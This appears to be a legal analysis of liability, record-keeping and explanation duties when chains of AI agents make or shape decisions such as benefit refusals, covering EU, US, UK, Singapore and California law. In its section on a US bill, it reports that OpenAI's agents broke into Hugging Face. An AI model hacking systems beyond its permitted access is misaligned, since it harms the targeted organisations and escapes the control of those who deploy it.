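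These rulings settle only what the applicants may try to prove, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on *disparate impact*, under which a practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to proceed as a group, and in September 2026 they asked for class status. Hoff (2026), in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court not to let workers proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show it had used the tools against them in the same way.

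Disparate impact matters for chains because a group can base its claim on results, without tracing any individual decision. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants' experts found that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. Chance almost never produces such a difference, but with very many applicants, even a small difference in rejection rates can reach 18 standard deviations. For example, if employers reject 50% of applicants on average and 50.9% of a group of one million, the difference is 18 standard deviations but less than one percentage point.

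Workday is expected to argue that the applicants lump together different products, employers and jobs. Companies in a chain could make this argument even more easily, because each customer may connect a different set of agents, and agents that choose their own partners may choose different ones each time.

The benefit claimant could argue that C's company was the office's agent, because the office delegated the medical assessment to it. However, the Mobley rulings interpret discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents. They would be persuasive if C's assessments put people with a particular disability at a disadvantage, but they are much less useful to one person whose letter B misread.

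### How a missing record can lose the case in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals directly with software and missing evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

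Software counts as a product, except for free open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A component is anything built into a product or connected with it. The product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. The component's own manufacturer is liable too. This answers much of Srinivasan's worry about assembly, because liability does not depend on anyone choosing the components in advance. Courts will still have to decide whether X "authorises" a connection to Z just by letting its agent search for helpers.

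The benefit claimant would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a refused payment by itself. If the refusal made the claimant ill, they would have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test that does not fit a summary well.

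Observer's imagined medical chain fits better. Suppose that X sells prescription software in the EU, that its agent relies on agents from Y and Z, and that a patient is injured by the wrong drug. The patient's case against X could run like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the prescription, the packet and a doctor's report.
2. The court orders X to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets. It can also require a form that people can easily understand, so X may not get away with handing over a million lines of log.
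3. If X doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If injuries like this one typically result from that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.
5. X can try to rebut both presumptions.

Step 3 may have a loophole. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and X could argue that this doesn't include a log it never kept. A company that recorded nothing might then seem better off than one that kept a log and hid it.

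A separate presumption narrows the loophole. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume whichever of these the patient shows to be likely. Such difficulty may well arise when three companies' agents work in a chain and there is no record of the handoffs. A missing log isn't enough by itself, because the patient must still show that the defect or the link is likely.

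Without a record of what its agent received and sent, X will find the case hard to defend. Once the court presumes a defect, X has to show that its product worked properly, and that record would have been the natural proof. Y has a similar problem. As a component's manufacturer, it isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of X's product or from X's instructions to Y, so it needs its own evidence of what X asked for. Some other laws require certain systems to keep logs. If a court regards such a duty as a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, breaking it would be another ground for presuming a defect.

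### A US bill about agents that hack

US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that existing hacking laws generally require someone to act intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A company would be liable if it knowingly operates an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

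The test for operator liability is puzzling because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, but this wording applies it to the software. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's earlier description, in which users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". That test makes more sense because a court can examine what a company knew when it deployed the agent.

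The bill would let prosecutors and injured parties look at each company in a chain separately, but only for hacking. It would not cover a careless summary, a wrong prescription or a refused benefit. The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote about what would happen if it did. Its prospects look uncertain, since Krishnan reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

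### What contracts and insurance change

Some legislators are trying to make AI companies pay for harm, but the companies' terms can shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a leading provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term allocates liability between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The EU directive also forbids companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

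The usual protection for a customer is an *indemnity*, the supplier's promise to reimburse it if someone sues. As Observer points out, this doesn't prevent the lawsuit, and the supplier almost certainly caps what it will pay. Suppose the benefit office has to compensate 150 people for wrong refusals at £4,000 each, £600,000 in total. C's company has promised to cover losses that C causes, up to one year's fees of £200,000. Even if C caused every error, the office would be left with £400,000. If the errors came from B, C's company would owe nothing. (These figures are invented.)

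Liability caps are a bigger problem when agents choose their own partners. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract can bind a company even if its software made the deal and no human reviewed it. Suppose X's agent accepts Y's terms, which cap Y's liability at $100. If a patient then wins $1 million from X, X may recover only $100 from Y because of a clause that nobody at X has read. X can prevent this by limiting which terms its agent may accept.

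Insurance could cover what indemnities don't, unless the policy excludes losses that AI causes. One company's exclusion can affect the others in the chain. If X's policy covers such losses but Z's excludes them, X's insurer may pay the patient, and Z may have too little money to reimburse it. A company that connects its agents to other companies' agents should therefore ask to see those companies' insurance policies as well as asking for indemnities.

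Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion in Washington about requiring insurance for catastrophic AI risks, on the model of the US law for nuclear power. Experts there said the risks would be hard to price because the technology changes fast and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

Insurance relies on losses being largely independent, and shared weaknesses undermine that. Suppose 100 companies each face a 1% chance per year of losing £1 million. The insurer expects to pay £1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five in one year is below one in 1,000, so £5 million in reserve is nearly always enough. If all 100 use the same model and fail together, the average is still £1 million a year, but about once in a century the insurer owes £100 million. An insurer that can't tell which case applies has a good reason to exclude AI or charge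 a lot to cover it.

### Three ways to divide the loss

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff and an identity for every agent that can be traced to its developer. She also asks legislators to specify how companies should share liability when their agents combine without a human's direct approval, and lists three possible rules.

Suppose that the late payment in the example claim cost the claimant £6,000 and that a court can award that sum. The office bought A and B from two different companies. The court puts 50% of the fault on the office for keeping the letter from D and the official, 30% on B's provider, and 20% on C's company for not querying the summary.

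| Rule | What the claimant can collect | If C's company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | £6,000 from any one of the three | Still £6,000 |
| Shares by fault | £3,000 from the office, £1,800 from B's provider, £1,200 from C's company | £4,800 |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's provider | £6,000 from A's provider, unless it rebuts the presumption | Still £6,000, unless A's provider rebuts the presumption |

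*Joint and several liability* means that the claimant can demand the whole sum from any liable party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. The claimant has to show that a defendant is liable, but not the size of its share. The EU directive uses this rule for the damage it covers. The rule can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault. C's company, for example, might have to pay £6,000 when its share is £1,200. Large companies may respond by refusing to connect their agents to those of small suppliers that couldn't repay them. The directive gives small software companies some protection by letting a manufacturer that uses their component agree in advance not to recover its losses from them.

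Dividing the loss by fault is fairer to the defendants, but the claimant loses part of the compensation when one of them is bankrupt or can't be found. It also depends most on the trace, which may not show whether B or C caused the refusal. The parties could dispute every percentage point of fault, and the experts' fees might exceed the value of the claim.

Under the third rule, the claimant knows whom to sue before anyone examines the logs. The rule also gives the provider of the coordinating agent a reason to record handoffs and restrict which agents may join, which it is often well placed to do. In the example claim, A's provider would use the trace to show that B misread the letter. It might still be partly liable, because A gave B a narrow instruction and had the claim form, which may have contradicted C's assessment. Without a trace, A's provider would probably pay for the other agents'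 mistakes as well as its own.

That result would be hard to justify if A is a general product that thousands of customers set up for themselves. The office may have written A's instruction to B, and it decided not to show the letter to D or the official. A presumption against the deployer would suit this case better. The claimant already knows the office's name from the refusal letter, but may have no way to find out who built A. The office chose the providers and negotiated their contracts, so it can pursue them for their shares.

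## What the law requires a decision-maker to record, supervise and explain

People who sue for compensation have to prove a loss, but other legal duties bind the benefit office from the first benefit claim it handles, even if it never harms anyone. Some of the most detailed of these duties in Europe don't apply yet, and much of what governments publish about agents is non-binding guidance. Suppose the fictional office is in an EU country.

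### When an upstream score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Someone who depends on benefit payments can hardly consent freely, so the benefit office would need such a law.

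The office will reply that Article 22 doesn't apply, because an official approves every refusal. But that approval may not count as human involvement, because the official in the example never sees the doctor's letter. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, although courts cite them.

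In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, examined an earlier step in the decision chain. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

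The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

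The benefit office and C's company could get into the same position, with the company saying that the office decides and the office saying that it doesn't know how C reached its assessment. If officials refuse nearly everyone whom C finds fit for work, C's assessment looks much like a SCHUFA score, and a claimant could argue that it is the decision even though a person signs at the end. If that argument succeeded, the office would face more than a duty to explain. Its whole process would be unlawful unless a law authorised automated decisions on health data, because the CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

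The ruling's reach is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court took the German court's description of the banks' behaviour as given. In a dispute about a chain, the parties would have to prove how strongly officials rely on an agent. Suppose C finds 3,000 people fit for work in a year and officials refuse 2,970 of their claims, or 99%. If the officials read each doctor's letter and reached their own view, that figure may show only that C is usually right. Planted test cases in which C's finding is wrong would be better evidence, because officials who refuse those claims too are relying on C.

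B's summary is a harder case than C's assessment. It was the main cause of the refusal, but a summary doesn't recommend an outcome, and the ruling concerned a numerical score. No ruling discussed here covers text that one model writes for another.

It also matters whether C's company is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a *processor*, which handles the data on another organisation's behalf. SCHUFA was a controller. If C's company only follows the office's instructions, it is probably a processor, and the office itself has to answer for C's work. Under the GDPR, their contract must require the company to help with claimants' requests.

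### What an explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

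An expert for the Vienna court wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand it. However complex the system is, the company must explain, briefly and clearly, the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", and which of the person's data it used. The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

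So sending the claimant the whole trace would not explain the decision, but the benefit office needs the trace to write an explanation and shouldn't rely on A's own account instead. A useful explanation might be: "We refused your claim because our system recorded that you can work ten hours. If it had recorded ten hours as the most you can work, it would have proposed payment." To say the second sentence truthfully, the office has to run the chain again with a corrected summary, probably several times.

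If C's company calls its instructions a trade secret, the ruling requires the party that has to explain to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the claimant may see. A country can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access, as Austria did.

The claimant may get more help from a simpler right, which lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The CJEU confirms that this includes profiles the organisation generated itself, so the claimant should be able to get B's summary and C's assessment. The claimant knows how ill they are and can get the letter from their doctor, so they could notice within a minute that "can work ten hours" is wrong, which nobody at the office could see.

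### Plans to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital law. Article 22, which now begins with a right, would instead list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that campaigns against parts of the package, objects that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

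The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), also kept the right. It added that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help banks and insurers much more than the benefit office, which has no contract with the claimant.

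According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Until the Council and the Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

Another part of the package could matter more to claimants. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A claimant who wants B's summary in order to win an appeal might have been refused on that basis. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that the Council's version requires the organisation to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause damage. An organisation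 would not be able to refuse an ordinary request before an appeal on this ground.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The GDPR covers personal data, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. The Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Act is binding law, but most of these duties haven't taken effect yet.

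| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | What it could mean for the example claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring | A log of the handoffs between A, B, C, D and E |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, override it and stop it | A screen that shows what D's check didn't cover |
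| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | C's company keeps its own part of the record |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support; suitable input data where the deployer controls them; monitoring; keeping its logs for at least six months; telling people that it uses the system | An official who can judge medical evidence, and better input for C than one summary |
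| 86 | Deployer | A clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if an affected person asks | A letter that tells the claimant about the summary and the assessment |

These duties leave much unspecified. Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The benefit office's provider could therefore argue that it is enough to record which agent ran and when, without the text of the summary. The six-month minimum for keeping logs also ends two months before the claimant in the example appeals. Other laws may require longer storage, but under the AI Act alone the office could lawfully have deleted the evidence by then. Articles 14 and 26 require people who are able to oversee the system but set no minimum time per case, although time is what the official lacks most.

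Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR because it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, so a claimant wouldn't have to show that the person's approval was a formality.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the EU separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the package so it could extend the deadlines in time, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so the claimant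 probably can't use it before December 2027 either. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so an office that installs its chain early may have even longer.

### Agents that nobody chose in advance

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and is written for systems with a known provider and a stated purpose. Srinivasan points out that when an agent picks another company's tool during a task, none of the companies involved can see the whole chain, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

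The office remains a deployer whatever its agents do, but it could also become a provider. It becomes one if it uses a general-purpose agent to decide benefit claims, because that turns a system with no high-risk purpose into a high-risk one. It can also become one by substantially changing a high-risk system in a way the original provider didn't plan for. Letting A recruit helpers from a marketplace might be such a change. The office would then owe the provider's duties in the table too, even though it built none of the agents.

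The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A's provider can sign one with C's company, but can't easily do so with a translation service that A finds while it is working, unless the marketplace makes every seller accept suitable terms first. A list of approved agents, which the provider tests as part of the system, fits the Act much better than letting A choose freely.

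A less obvious problem is where one system ends and the next begins. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and its introduction gives file handling and document translation as examples of preparatory work. If each agent is a separate system, B's provider could claim that a summary is mere preparation. The duty to keep logs would then apply to C, which only received the error, but not to B, which caused the refusal. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that evaluate personal aspects such as someone's health, and B's summary arguably did that. An authority could also treat the five agents as one system, since the office uses them for a single purpose. This reading seems better, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duties by splitting its product into small agents. It also matches the SCHUFA ruling, in which the CJEU refused to treat the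 score as merely a preparatory act.

The AI Act doesn't define agents. The Commission has since proposed rules for software that acts on its user's behalf, but only for shopping. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the text of 11 November, under which consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. A similar rule would be useful where an agent picks a medical assessor, but the proposal doesn't cover decisions by public offices.

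### Britain, Singapore and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter approach still applies to health data, so a British benefit office would gain little from the change.

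The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A claimant could use that wording to argue that approving C's assessment in two minutes isn't meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

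Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It considers how agents may develop and what risks they pose to personal data, and it stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. The report isn't formal guidance and creates no duties beyond those in the Act.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from January 2026, is the first government framework specifically for such systems, according to Srinivasan. It advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do, make particular people accountable, build in technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and checks on whether that approval works. It addresses the problems of a chain of AI systems more directly than anything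 in the AI Act's text, but it is voluntary, so a claimant can't enforce it.

California's privacy agency has adopted binding regulations on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. They cover businesses, which must comply from January 2027, but not public offices. The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without the doctor's letter, the official in the example would fail the second condition. The Californian text defines human involvement more clearly than Article 22, which leaves courts to work out what "solely" means.

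The California legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, and sent it to the governor at the start of September 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. If employers rely primarily on such a system, a human must review the decision. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, the reviewer must also corroborate the decision, and workers can ask to see the data behind it. A manager who approves a decision after only rereading the system's own report has not corroborated it.

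The governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that the bill also covered hiring and promotion, and that he objected because it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 is narrower, but it still has to distinguish between relying on a system "solely", relying on it "primarily" and merely using it. An employer whose AI agents select what a manager reads could claim that the manager merely uses them, even though the agents control everything the manager knows about the worker.

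### What the claimant can ask the office

The claimant could make these requests to the office under the European rules. The last column assumes that the office logged which agents ran but kept none of their texts.

| Request | Legal basis | What the office must produce | What poor records prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send me the data you hold about me" | GDPR, Article 15 | The file, B's summary and C's assessment | It can't show the words "can work ten hours" |
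| "Correct what is wrong" | GDPR, Article 16 | A corrected summary | It can't tell which other outputs repeated the error |
| "Did a person decide this?" | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whether it made an automated decision | It can't show what the official saw or considered |
| "How did you reach this result?" | GDPR, Article 15, if Article 22 applies | The procedure and principles it actually applied | It can describe the design but not what happened in this case |
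| "What part did AI play?" | AI Act, Article 86, probably from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | It can't say that the refusal depended on a summary |

National law usually also requires an office to give reasons for refusing a benefit, whoever or whatever prepared the decision. Poor records don't excuse an office from any of these duties. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and requires the controller to show that it complies with this and other principles. If the office can't show where "can work ten hours" came from, that failure may itself be a breach, even if the refusal was right. The GDPR's storage limits are a weak justification for deleting the summary while the claimant can still appeal.

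Enforcing the right to an explanation can take years. In the Austrian case, a court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, and that decision became final. The city authority then refused to enforce it, and the CJEU didn't rule until February 2025. A sick claimant can't wait that long for money, so they should appeal against the refusal of their claim straight away and request the data at the same time. The office normally has one month to answer the request. If the office kept B's summary of the doctor's letter, the claimant can send the tribunal both documents.
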